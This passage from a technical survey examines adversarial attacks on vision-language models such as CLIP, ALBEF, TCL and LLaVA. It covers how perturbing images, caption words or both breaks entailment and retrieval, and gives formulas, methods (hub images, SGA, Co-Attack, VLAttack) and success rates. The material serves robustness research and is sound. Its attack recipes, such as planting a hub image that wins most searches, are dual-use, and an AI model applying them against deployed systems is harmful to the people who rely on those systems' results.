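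But those rates reflect an attack on the separate encoders, which affects ALBEF's entailment label only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues gave the same explanation for this weakness in their joint attacks. Yet their image-only attack on the label itself, which needs access to the whole model, broke more than 70% of entailment pairs in both ALBEF and TCL with a quarter of the pixel budget that Wu and colleagues allowed. Their pairs were all of the kind that should be easiest to break, which accounts for some of the difference, but changing the image alone could not have produced such rates if the task required disturbing both inputs.

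The logic of the task supports the same conclusion. A true caption loses its entailment label as soon as one of its claims appears false, and misreading the image is enough to cause that. Joint perturbation makes entailment easier to break, especially for an attacker with access only to the encoders, but it isn't necessary. It is unclear whether this also holds when the attacker wants the model to accept a false caption as true. The attacker may then need to change the image to support one claim and reword the caption to make another less specific, so the two inputs could depend on each other more than in any of the published results.

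## Cross-modal retrieval: changing a ranking

An attack on retrieval targets a ranking rather than a fixed answer or label. The model scores every item in the gallery, and a search succeeds at R@1 when a correct item scores higher than every wrong one. An attacker can lower the scores of the correct items or raise the score of a wrong one, and the change needed depends on the other items in the gallery.

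### When a match fails

Let *v* be a query photograph, *C* the captions in the gallery that describe it, and *W* all the other captions. The margin is the gap between the best correct caption and the best wrong one:

$$m(v) = \max_{t \in C} s(v,t) - \max_{t \in W} s(v,t)$$

The search succeeds at R@1 if the margin is positive. At R@*k* it fails only when at least *k* wrong captions outscore the best correct one, so the second term becomes the *k*-th highest score in *W*. In text-to-image search, a caption *t* normally has a single correct photograph *v*\*, and the margin is

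$$m(t) = s(t,v^*) - \max_{v \neq v^*} s(t,v)$$

Suppose the query is a photograph of a man painting a wall from a ladder, and the gallery holds three captions. The scores below are invented.

| Caption | Correct? | No attack | Noise aimed at caption 1 | Noise aimed at captions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A man in a green shirt on a ladder | Yes | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2. A painter reaching for the top of a wall | Yes | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
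| 3. A man climbing a tree | No | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Margin | | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The noise aimed at caption 1 lowers that caption's score by 0.12, but caption 2 keeps nearly the same score and now ranks first, so the search still succeeds. The noise aimed at both captions lowers caption 1's score by less, but it causes the wrong caption to rank first.

Text-to-image search lacks this protection. If someone searches with caption 1, only one photograph is correct. It scores 0.34 before the attack, and a photograph of a man in a tree might score 0.30. The noise aimed at caption 1 lowers the correct photograph's score to 0.22, so the wrong photograph ranks above it and the search fails.

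A larger gallery also makes a ranking easier to break, because it is more likely to contain a wrong caption that scores close to the right one. In the example, no attack could break R@2 because there was only one wrong caption. Adding "A man in a green jacket on a roof" with a score of 0.33 would cut the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 before any attack. Results from the standard test sets fit this. *On Success and Simplicity* repeated several older attacks, including one that changes a single word per caption, chosen with the help of ALBEF. That attack broke 29.2% of CLIP's image-to-text matches on Flickr30K and 53.2% on MSCOCO, whose test gallery is five times as large. The two datasets also differ in their photographs and captions, so gallery size may not explain the whole difference.

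In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) treat the margin geometrically. Each pair of a correct and a wrong caption defines a boundary in the embedding space, and the wrong caption ranks higher once the image's embedding crosses it. The distance to the boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by the distance between the two captions' embeddings. An attack on R@10 for a photograph with five captions has to put ten wrong captions ahead of all five correct ones, so the image's embedding must end up on the wrong side of 50 boundaries.

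### Queries and stored items

Changing a query affects only one search, but a changed gallery item is ranked in every search, so it can drop out of results where it belongs and appear in unrelated ones.

Attack studies rarely separate these cases, but the direction of the search distinguishes them. A changed caption is the query in text-to-image search and a stored item in image-to-text search. Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023), changed one word per caption and tested ALBEF on Flickr30K. This broke 27.5% of text-to-image matches but only 11.6% of image-to-text matches. In image-to-text search, a photograph has about five correct captions, and all of them must fall behind a wrong one. *On Success and Simplicity* reports rates of 11.0% and 1.1% at R@10, so the gap is smaller in percentage points but the ratio grows from about 2.4 to 10.

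Changing the image has a more even effect, breaking 58.7% of matches when the photographs are stored items and 52.5% when they are queries. Noise in a photograph can lower its similarity to all five captions at once, whereas a word substitution affects only the caption that contains it. Several correct captions therefore protect a search better against text changes than against image changes.

Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers usually can't access the text that users type, but can often tamper with images that a system collects automatically. They therefore attack text-to-image search by leaving the query unchanged and adding one universal perturbation to every stored image. The perturbation is either faint noise over the whole picture or a visible patch covering part of it. To compute it, they find the wrong matches with the highest similarity for each image in a set, then adjust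 the perturbation so that these outrank the correct ones. Whether an attacker could do this in practice depends on who controls the search index.

### A stored image that wins most searches

An attacker can also leave every correct item alone and add a wrong one that outscores them all. Embedding spaces with many dimensions naturally contain hubs, items that are unusually close to many unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, create such hubs deliberately. They take a set *Q* of 100 sample queries and average their embeddings, each scaled to length one:

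$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{f_T(q)}{\lVert f_T(q) \rVert}$$

Here *f*<sub>T</sub> is the text encoder. The attacker then uses PGD to move the embedding of an arbitrary image as close to *c* as a pixel budget of 16/255 allows. This requires white-box access to the encoders but no knowledge of the other images in the gallery.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues added one such image to the 5,000 MSCOCO test photographs and searched with all 25,000 captions. With ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text, sound and other inputs in one space, the hub came first in more than 21,000 searches, while the strongest natural hub came first in 102. The right photograph came first in 48.4% of searches before the hub was added and 10.9% after. R@10 barely changed, falling from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes up only one of the ten places, though an attacker could add more. With the pixel budget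 halved to 8/255, the hub still came first in 62.8% of searches.

The attack works because even true matches have modest scores. In ImageBind, the average similarity between a photograph and its own caption is 0.311, while the hub averages 0.392 with captions in general. Images and captions occupy separate regions of the embedding space. A random photograph has an average similarity of only 0.014 to the captions, so an image moved to the middle of the caption region outranks almost every ordinary photograph. Image-to-image search is harder to attack this way because photographs already lie fairly close together. On a dataset of bird pictures, an ImageBind hub came first in only 5.5% of such searches.

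A hub attack changes one stored image and leaves the query and the correct photograph unchanged. This is strong evidence that retrieval can fail when only one input changes, though the attack's pixel budget of 16/255 is eight times the 2/255 used in most retrieval studies.

Hubs can also target a single topic. Zhang, Suya and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and built hubs for individual groups. These hubs came first in every search from the target group and in 8.6% of other searches. Querybank normalisation, which scales down the scores of items that score unusually well across a bank of typical queries, lowered the success of general hubs from 85.1% to zero. But topic hubs still came first in 95.3% of their target searches, because they stand out much less in a bank of mixed queries.

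Without white-box access, the attack's success depends on having a model similar to the target. Zhang, Suya and colleagues built hubs on three models and tested them on a fourth. The hubs came first in about 76% of searches when the fourth model was ImageBind or a version of CLIP that shares its core image encoder, and in at most 0.2% when it was either of the other two.

### Two rounds of ranking

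CLIP ranks the gallery by similarity alone, while ALBEF and TCL use similarity only to pick a shortlist, which the multimodal encoder then reorders. An attack on ALBEF or TCL can therefore succeed at either stage. If it pushes the correct item off the shortlist, the multimodal encoder can't bring it back. If the correct item drops from first place to thirtieth but stays on the shortlist, the multimodal encoder may return it to the top. But the multimodal encoder works with vectors from the same image and text encoders that the attack has disturbed, so the reordering is not an independent check.

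In the white-box tests by Lu and colleagues, the second round gave no consistent protection. Image-only attacks broke 52.5% of image-to-text matches in ALBEF and 77.9% in TCL, compared with 70.9% in a version of CLIP with a transformer image encoder. A second round might be more useful against hubs, because a hub that resembles captions in general would still have to pass as a good match for a particular caption. This is a guess, because Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested only systems that rank by similarity.

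### Why an attack on one caption transfers poorly

Co-Attack changes both the image and the text, working from a single image-caption pair. Lu and colleagues found that using only one pair causes many of its failures under transfer. The altered image is far from the caption used in the attack, but in the target model it may still be close to one of the photograph's other captions, as in the ladder example. Of the Co-Attack images that fooled ALBEF, 50.5% failed on TCL in a way that involved another correct caption.

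Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses all of a photograph's captions, usually five, and works in three steps:

1. It changes one word in each caption to lower the caption's similarity to the original photograph.
2. It changes the photograph to lower its similarity to all the altered captions at once.
3. It goes back to the original caption and chooses a word change again, this time against the altered photograph.

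The second step looks for the altered image *v′* that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{r} \cos\big(f_T(t'_i),\ f_I(g(v', r))\big)$$

where *t′*<sub>i</sub> are the altered captions, *f*<sub>I</sub> is the image encoder and *g* resizes the image by a factor *r*. Lu and colleagues use five factors from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the noise can't depend on details that exist at only one size.

With a pixel budget of 2/255 and one changed word, attacks built on ALBEF succeed against TCL 45.4% of the time with SGA, compared with 15.2% with Co-Attack. Among attacks that succeed on ALBEF, the share that fail on TCL because of another caption falls to 28.9%. Between ALBEF and CLIP, the success rate rises less, from 23.6% to 33.4%. The corresponding share of failures drops only from 40.8% to 34.7%, so different kinds of model must differ in more than which caption matters.

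SGA's third step may be counterproductive. When *On Success and Simplicity* removed it, the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP rose from 32.4% to 35.7%. With the third step, the altered pairs were less similar in ALBEF itself, which suggests that the extra word search fitted the attack too closely to the source model.

### The order of inputs under transfer

Lu and colleagues report image-only, text-only and joint results for every pair of source and target models, using the same budgets throughout. The table shows attack success rates for image-to-text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K. CLIP-ViT has a transformer image encoder, and CLIP-CNN has a convolutional one. "Both, separately" combines the image-only and text-only changes without coordinating them.

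| Source | Target | Image-only | Text-only | Both, separately | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF (white-box) | 52.5% | 11.6% | 65.7% | 97.2% |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT (white-box) | 70.9% | 28.3% | 79.8% | 99.1% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 3.1% | 12.6% | 17.6% | 45.4% |
| ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 9.0% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| CLIP-ViT | ALBEF | 2.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | 5.4% | 30.4% | 30.8% | 38.8% |

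With white-box access, the image is the weaker input, as in the 2022 results, but the text is weaker when the attack is transferred from another model. This reversal holds for all four models, every transfer between them and both search directions. *On Success and Simplicity* repeated these attacks in 2026 and found the same reversal on MSCOCO as well.

The image rates fall sharply because the noise is fitted to one model. In the toy model from the discussion of reliance, an attacker lowers the score by about 3.5 by shifting every pixel value in the direction that reduces it. In a second model whose weights are the same size but have unrelated signs, about half of those shifts would lower the score and half would raise it, so it would typically change by only 0.005. If 55% of the signs agreed, the score would fall by about 0.35, a tenth of the original effect. Resizing the altered images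 for CLIP may also remove some of the noise, but that can't explain the low rate between ALBEF and TCL, which take images of the same size.

The text attack's success rates hardly depend on the source model. One-word changes break between 27% and 30% of CLIP-ViT's matches, whichever of the four models was used in choosing the word. Words chosen with ALBEF are slightly more effective against CLIP-ViT (29.3%) than words chosen with CLIP-ViT itself (28.3%). Against ALBEF, the rates range from 9% to 12%. The attack therefore probably does not exploit a quirk of one model.

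More likely, the substitution removes information that every model needs. In the supplement to *Transform to Transfer* (CVPR 2026), for example, "snowmobile riders" becomes "bike riders" and a "pink dress" becomes a "turquoise dress". A caption about bike riders no longer describes a photograph of snowmobiles, so a model that ranks it lower is arguably right.

A test in *On Success and Simplicity* supports this explanation. Deleting the substitute word from each caption before searching lowered SGA's transfer success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT only from 32.4% to 27.9%. Most of the damage must therefore come from the missing original word and the altered image, and little from the replacement word. The reversal under transfer does appear in the measurements, but it overstates how easily a harmless rewording makes retrieval fail.

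Changing the image adds little to a text attack when the source and target are different kinds of model. When attacks built on ALBEF are transferred to CLIP-ViT, SGA, which changes both image and text, beats the text-only attack by four percentage points in image-to-text search and by one in text-to-image search (44.2% against 43.2%). When the target is TCL, the same kind of model as ALBEF, the gain in image-to-text search is 33 points.

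### Larger budgets and newer attacks

The reversal also depends on the small pixel budget. The supplement to *Transform to Transfer* reports results for plain PGD at a larger budget of 8/255. Noise computed on ALBEF breaks 24.3% of TCL's image-to-text matches, and noise computed on TCL breaks 35.8% of ALBEF's. Both rates are well above the 12% to 13% that Lu and colleagues found for one-word changes, so between these two similar models the image is again the weaker input. Against CLIP-ViT, noise computed on ALBEF breaks only 10.7% of matches, and the text remains the weaker input.

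Joint attacks since SGA transfer much better, mostly because they depend less on the source model. *GLEAM* (Liu, Ouyang and Cui, 2025) applies global and local transformations to the image while computing the noise. *Transform to Transfer* learns which combination of transformations to use. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to correct the part of the perturbation that is specific to the source model.

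SimVLA, the method in *On Success and Simplicity*, changes SGA's procedure in three ways. It uses the photograph to decide which word matters most, drops the repeated word search, and, when computing the noise, ignores the caption word least related to the photograph. For attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at 2/255, it raises image-to-text success to 52.5%.

*Transform to Transfer* reports the largest gains. The table shows its image-to-text results on Flickr30K, with a pixel budget of 8/255 and one changed word.

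| Source | Target | SGA, R@1 | *Transform to Transfer*, R@1 | SGA, R@10 | *Transform to Transfer*, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 87.9% | 99.9% | 71.8% | 99.2% |
| ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 36.7% | 92.3% | 14.1% | 78.7% |
| CLIP-ViT | ALBEF | 22.4% | 81.0% | 5.6% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | 15.6% | 55.2% | 3.0% | 26.7% |

The R@10 results are more striking. Older attacks often moved the correct captions out of first place but left at least one in the top ten, where a user could still find it. The new attack usually removes every correct caption from the top ten, except in the transfer from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF. The exact gains are less certain, because *On Success and Simplicity* reports 42.9% for SGA instead of 36.7% in the transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at the same budget.

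None of these results separates the image's effect from the text's, but the image probably accounts for most of the improvement. One-word changes alone broke about 29% of CLIP-ViT's matches in the earlier tests, far below 92.3%. *On Success and Simplicity* also raised the pixel budget from 2/255 to 16/255 while keeping the limit of one word, and the success rate of SA-AET, a successor to SGA, rose from 37.8% to 71.3%. Since only the pixel budget changed, the increase must come from the altered image, either alone or in combination with the changed word.

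Newer single-input figures exist for universal perturbations. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) compute one noise pattern for all images, with a budget of 12/255, and one trigger word for all captions. To find the trigger, they hide each word in the training captions in turn to see which ones matter most to the embeddings, then insert those words into other captions and keep the most disruptive one. In an attack, the trigger replaces the most important word of each caption. The table shows their Flickr30K results with the text or image part of the attack removed. The source model is CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

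| Target | Image-to-text: image-only | Text-only | Joint | Text-to-image: image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 40.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 36.8% | 32.0% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 28.3% | 41.5% | 55.0% | 45.7% | 64.8% | 79.4% |
| ALBEF | 20.3% | 22.7% | 41.0% | 21.2% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
| TCL | 24.3% | 35.3% | 52.4% | 24.4% | 69.1% | 77.0% |

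The weaker input varies with the target model, even with the same source, task and budgets. The image is weaker in two of the CLIP models, and the text is weaker in the third and in both fused models. The largest differences are in text-to-image search on ALBEF and TCL, where the trigger word replaces the most important word in the query. Many of the altered queries no longer describe the original photograph, so the text-only rates include searches that would be scored as wrong even for a perfect model.

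## What happens when both inputs are perturbed

The claim that a task "needs both" inputs perturbed can mean that neither perturbation works alone, that their effects add up, or that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. It is unclear from the common summary which of these holds for entailment and retrieval.

### Three meanings of "needs both"

In question answering or entailment, the margin *m* is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the model fails when *m* drops below zero. Let *d*<sub>image</sub> be the amount by which the image change alone lowers the margin, *d*<sub>text</sub> the amount for the word change alone, and *d*<sub>both</sub> the amount for both together.

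| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Neither change works alone | *d*<sub>image</sub> < *m* and *d*<sub>text</sub> < *m*, but *d*<sub>both</sub> > *m* |
| The effects add | *d*<sub>both</sub> = *d*<sub>image</sub> + *d*<sub>text</sub> |
| Together they do more than add | *d*<sub>both</sub> > *d*<sub>image</sub> + *d*<sub>text</sub> |

An example can fail only under joint perturbation even when the two effects just add. Suppose the margin is 1.0, the image change lowers it by 0.6, and the word change lowers it by 0.5. Neither change is enough alone, but together they lower the margin by 1.1 and the model fails.

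Success rates don't show how the effects combine. The table shows the results of applying the same two changes, whose effects simply add, to three invented sets of examples.

| Margins in the set | Image-only | Text-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Half between 0 and 0.4, half above 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

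A joint rate above the sum of the single rates, such as OFA's on VQAv2, therefore doesn't show that the changes amplify each other. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to record the margins with no change, with each change alone and with both.

Perturbing one input may fail because the other still carries the information the model needs. *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation* (2023) suggests this for models that write the end of a story from its text and a picture. Changing the text did more damage than changing the picture, and changing both did the most. The paper attributes this to the intact input, which can correct the shift caused by the altered one, but other explanations would also fit this ranking.

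Testing one input at a time can miss a model's weakness to joint perturbation. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) attacked several meme classifiers with image and text changes that were made separately and then combined. The attacker knew only the dataset. The two most affected models misclassified 73% and 67% of the examples they had previously got right, although neither stood out as vulnerable to image or text changes alone.

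### How two changes can cancel

In a fused model, each change moves the shared representation of the image and text. If the image change moves it by a length *a*, the word change by a length *b*, and the angle between these movements is β, the combined movement has length

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\beta}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the combined length is 1.32 at 60 degrees but only 0.87 at 120 degrees, which is shorter than the image change alone. The combined length equals that of the image change alone when cos β = −*b*/(2*a*), which is about 104 degrees here. Beyond that angle, adding the word change shortens the movement.

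Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on SNLI-VE and found that independently chosen image and word changes produce angles anywhere from 0 to 180 degrees. This spread is surprising because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Image and word changes probably act along some of the same directions, reinforcing each other on some examples and counteracting each other on others.

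The two perturbations can also cancel out when the changed text fits the changed image. Suppose noise makes a man look like a woman to the model, so it rejects the caption "A man is cooking in an apartment with a cat". If the attacker also replaces "man" with "person", the caption fits again and the model may predict "entailment" again.

The geometry is reversed in an aligned model such as CLIP, where the image and the caption have separate embeddings and the attacker wants to drive them apart. Moving both in the same direction leaves them about as close as before. If γ is the angle between the two movements, the gap between the embeddings changes by a vector of length

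$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\gamma}$$

With the same values of *a* and *b*, this gives 0.87 at 60 degrees and 1.32 at 120 degrees. An attacker therefore wants a small angle in a fused model and a large one in an aligned model.

In either case, the length of a movement only roughly predicts the damage, because a short movement straight towards another label can change the output, while a long one in a direction the model is insensitive to does nothing.

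### Co-Attack: choosing the image change to suit the words

Co-Attack, the joint method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to prevent cancellation by fitting the image change to a word change that it has already made. For a fused model, let *M*(*v*, *t*) be the output of the multimodal encoder for image *v* and text *t*. The attack first picks the altered text *t′* that moves this output furthest while the image is still intact. It then uses PGD to look for the altered image *v′* that maximises

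$$D\big(M(v',t'),\,M(v,t')\big) + \alpha_1\, D\big(M(v',t'),\,M(v,t)\big)$$

where *D* measures the difference between two outputs. The left-hand term is the movement that the image change causes once the new text is in place. The right-hand term is the total movement away from the original pair, which is small when the two changes cancel.

For an aligned model, the image search maximises

$$D\big(f_I(v'),\,f_I(v)\big) + \alpha_2\, D\big(f_I(v'),\,f_T(t')\big)$$

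where *f*<sub>I</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub> are the image and text encoders. This pushes the altered image away from both the original image and the altered caption.

Zhang and colleagues set both weights, α₁ and α₂, to 3. They also tried values from 0 to 5 and found that any weight above zero made the attack stronger than a weight of zero, and that the exact value mattered little from 1 upwards. For CLIP, the comparison with zero directly tests coordination, because setting α₂ to zero removes the caption from the formula, so the image change does not depend on the caption. On SNLI-VE, Co-Attack brought most of the angles in the fused representation below 90 degrees.

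The attacker perturbs the text first because it is harder to adjust than the image. The attacker can replace only one word and has ten candidates for it, so there may be no replacement that complements a given image change. PGD can fit the image noise to whichever word the attacker has picked.

*On Success and Simplicity* tested both orders for attacks transferred between models and confirmed that changing the text first works better. It attributes this to word changes transferring better than image noise, which makes the changed caption a more useful target when searching for the image perturbation. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), a newer attack on retrieval, also starts with the text.

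Like *On Success and Simplicity*, *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) drops the final word search of SGA, the set-level retrieval attack, and reports that this step leaves examples closer to the originals.

An attacker who makes the text adjustable as well as the image doesn't have to choose which to perturb first. Ramesh Babu and colleagues do this, so each round of their attack can update both the image and the question from the same loss.

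### Separate or fused representations as the target

An attack's target largely determines whether it appears to need changes to both image and text to succeed on visual entailment. The table gives success rates from Zhang and colleagues for pairs labelled entailment, with a pixel budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. The joint attacks do not coordinate the image and text changes.

| What the attack disturbs | ALBEF, image-only | ALBEF, joint | TCL, image-only | TCL, joint |
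|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors of the separate encoders | 31.8% | 39.5% | 19.0% | 36.6% |
| All vectors of the multimodal encoder | 42.3% | 52.7% | 32.9% | 49.9% |
| The label scores | 77.3% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 66.5% |

Changing a word as well as the image raises the attack's success rate by 8 to 18 points when the attack targets the separate encoders or the multimodal encoder, but lowers it by 6 to 7 points when the attack targets the label scores.

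The fused representation matters so much for entailment because the model predicts the label from it. An attack on the separate encoders can change their outputs a lot in directions that the multimodal encoder hardly uses. Attacking through the multimodal encoder wastes less of the perturbation budget because the gradients include the interaction between image and text.

Retrieval is different because ALBEF uses the separate image and text embeddings to choose its shortlist. In image-to-text search on Flickr30K, joint attacks on all the vectors did about equal damage whether they targeted the separate encoders or the multimodal encoder. Attacking only the multimodal encoder's summary vector did little more than half the damage of attacking the separate encoders' summary vectors. Noise that spoils the multimodal summary vector for one image-caption pair may leave the embeddings used for the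 shortlist largely intact.

### How much coordination adds

Zhang and colleagues compared Co-Attack with an image-only attack, single-source adversarial perturbations (SSAP), which applies PGD to the image. The table also includes their uncoordinated joint attack. Entailment figures are success rates, while retrieval figures are probably drops in R@1 for image-to-text search. The last two columns split Co-Attack's gain over SSAP into the effect of adding an uncoordinated word change and the further effect of coordination.

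| Task and model | SSAP | Uncoordinated joint | Co-Attack | Adding a word change | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, ALBEF | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 | −6.7 | +8.7 |
| Entailment, TCL | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 | −6.0 | +10.0 |
| Retrieval on Flickr30K, CLIP-ViT | 56.20 | 64.00 | 73.80 | +7.8 | +9.8 |
| Retrieval on MSCOCO, CLIP-ViT | 41.44 | 46.34 | 50.98 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
| Retrieval on Flickr30K, ALBEF | 66.10 | 65.70 | 70.60 | −0.4 | +4.9 |
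| Retrieval on MSCOCO, ALBEF | 54.30 | 60.54 | 58.84 | +6.2 | −1.7 |

The coordinated attack gains only 2 points over the image-only attack for entailment on ALBEF, but almost 18 for retrieval on CLIP-ViT with Flickr30K. This difference comes mainly from the uncoordinated word change, which weakens the attack by 6.7 points in entailment and strengthens it by 7.8 in retrieval. Coordination itself adds about the same in both cases, 8.7 and 9.8 points, so the difference is not strong evidence that retrieval depends more on changing both inputs.

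A likely reason is that the two image attacks depend on the text in different ways. For entailment, PGD computes the noise using the original caption, so the noise no longer matches the caption once a word changes. For CLIP, PGD computes the noise from the image embedding alone, so changing the caption creates no such mismatch. In entailment, at least 6.7% of the pairs must fail under the image change alone but survive when the word changes as well, because adding the word change lowers the attack's success rate by that much.

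The comparison also mixes tasks, models and attack targets. SSAP and Co-Attack target the label scores for entailment and the embeddings for retrieval, so the image-only attack is already strong in entailment and leaves less room for improvement. When ALBEF is the model in both tasks, the difference is much smaller. Co-Attack gains 2.0 points over SSAP in entailment and 4.5 on each of the two retrieval datasets. Even these retrieval gains are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues' earlier analysis reports 60.0 on Flickr30K, rather than 66.1, for what appears to be the same image-only attack on ALBEF. Using the lower figure would raise the Flickr30K gain to 10.6 points.

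The gain also depends on the search method. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over five copies of the image with scaled pixel values, the image-only attack on ALBEF's Flickr30K retrieval improved to 70.2, almost matching ordinary Co-Attack. In visual entailment, the same technique weakened the image-only attack more than Co-Attack, so the joint method's lead grew from 2.0 to 6.2 points.

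Coordinating the image and text perturbations has the clearest advantage against CLIP-ViT when longer lists of results are considered. For image-to-text search on Flickr30K, R@10 falls by 42.2 points with SSAP, 52.9 with uncoordinated changes and 74.9 with Co-Attack. Pushing an image away from an altered caption seems to remove all the correct captions from the top ten results, where less coordinated changes often leave one.

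### VLAttack: changing both inputs only as a last resort

Yin and colleagues want to avoid unnecessary changes, so their method, VLAttack, alters both inputs only if it can't succeed with one. It stops as soon as the target model's answer changes:

1. It changes the image alone, because pixels are easier to search.
2. If that fails, it restores the original image and tries replacing a word.
3. If that also fails, it takes the altered sentences in order of similarity to the original and continues adjusting the already altered image for each one.

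VLAttack starts with the image and Co-Attack with the text because VLAttack first tests whether changing one input is enough, while Co-Attack always changes both. When VLAttack reaches its joint stage, it fixes the words before fitting the image noise to them, as Co-Attack does.

An ablation by Yin and colleagues, which removes parts of their method, comes close to separating the meanings of "needs both". They compared four versions, using OFA on VQAv2 and SNLI-VE, and Unitab on VQAv2 and RefCOCO. The image attack alone succeeded least often. Trying a word change whenever the image attack failed raised success, so on some examples the word change fools the model when the image change does not. Combining the finished altered image with each altered sentence raised success again, so some examples fool the model only when both inputs change. The full method, which adjusts the image to each sentence,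 succeeded most often.

These comparisons partly address the objection that a joint attack just gets more attempts. The image-only version used 40 PGD steps, the same total as the full method, but made fewer queries to the target model because it had no sentences to test.

Another experiment fixed the total at 40 steps and varied how many VLAttack spent on the image alone before the joint stage. On ViLT with VQAv2, success was highest with 5 initial steps and fell steadily as that number rose to 40, which left none for the joint stage. So for the same number of gradient steps, adjusting the image alongside new words was more effective than adjusting the image alone. Yin and colleagues used 20 initial steps for their main results because a shorter image stage led to more altered text. Their 78.1% joint success rate for ViLT therefore reflects a compromise between effectiveness and natural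 wording.

### Tests of coordination from 2025 and 2026

A convincing test needs image-only, text-only, uncoordinated joint and coordinated joint results from the same method. Recent studies rarely provide all four. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report only the coordinated joint result for their own attack, and some of their comparisons with other methods are unreliable. Their baseline rates for GIT on question answering, 51.16% and 78.82%, are the same as those Yin and colleagues published for OFA. Their GIT baselines on visual reasoning, 18.66% and 41.78%, match OFA's results on visual entailment, which is a different task.

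Zhang, Bai and Huang test their universal attack on retrieval with each input perturbed alone and with both perturbed together. They choose the noise and the trigger word separately, so the results show what to expect without coordination. For image-to-text search on ALBEF, for example, the joint attack would succeed 38.4% of the time if the two perturbations worked independently, close to the reported 41.0%. Across six target models and both search directions, the joint rate is within six percentage points of the rate expected under independence, sometimes above and sometimes below.

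*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) reports all four results. Its attack is designed to make a model answer "I am sorry" whatever the image and prompt, and adds a term to the loss that is meant to align the image and text changes. The paper measures success by how similar the reply is to that sentence, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the scores for LLaVA on images generated by DALL-E 3, averaged over captioning and classification questions.

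| Inputs changed | General questions | Specific questions | Average over four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| Image only | 0.438 | 0.829 | 0.693 |
| Text only | 0.543 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.710 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.872 |

For general questions, changing either input alone barely affects the score, but coordinated changes to both raise it by 0.382, far more than the sum of their separate effects. For specific questions, either change works well alone and coordination adds little. An attack on the same model could therefore require both changes for general questions but only one for specific questions.

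These figures need confirmation before anyone relies on them. In several rows of the main results, the method beats a competitor by exactly 0.050 on all four tasks, which separate measurements are unlikely to produce. The paper also gives two pixel budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. The text attack changes the vectors that represent the prompt, so the result may not correspond to any real sentence.

Models that process sound as well as pictures give clearer signs that changes to two inputs can either reinforce or oppose each other. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with misleading words in the speech, in the picture or in both. On questions about what is visible, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with misleading speech, 50.3% with misleading words in the picture and 83.1% when both suggested the same wrong answer. The joint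 rate is higher than the sum of the other two, so if all three rates cover the same questions, the attack succeeded on at least 8% of them only when both inputs were misleading.

When the speech and the picture suggested different wrong answers, the picture's success rate on these questions was 57.6%. On questions about what is audible, the conflict cut it from 46.2% to 27.1%. The perturbations are not small and one of the inputs is speech, so these numbers don't apply to image-text tasks. But they show directly how much it matters whether the two changes suggest the same answer.

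Joint perturbation can also help an attacker without raising the success rate. Weissl and colleagues tested newer vision-language models and found that changing both inputs succeeded about as often as changing the text alone, but usually with smaller edits to the text.

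## Whether the pattern holds in current generative models

Current generative models do every task through a prompt, which contains the instructions as well as the question or caption. The prompt Weissl and colleagues use for object localization is typical. It names the objects, limits the output to a JSON array (a machine-readable list), specifies what each entry must contain and gives an example. Changing an object's name can make the model look for the wrong thing, and changing the instructions can break the format of an otherwise correct answer.

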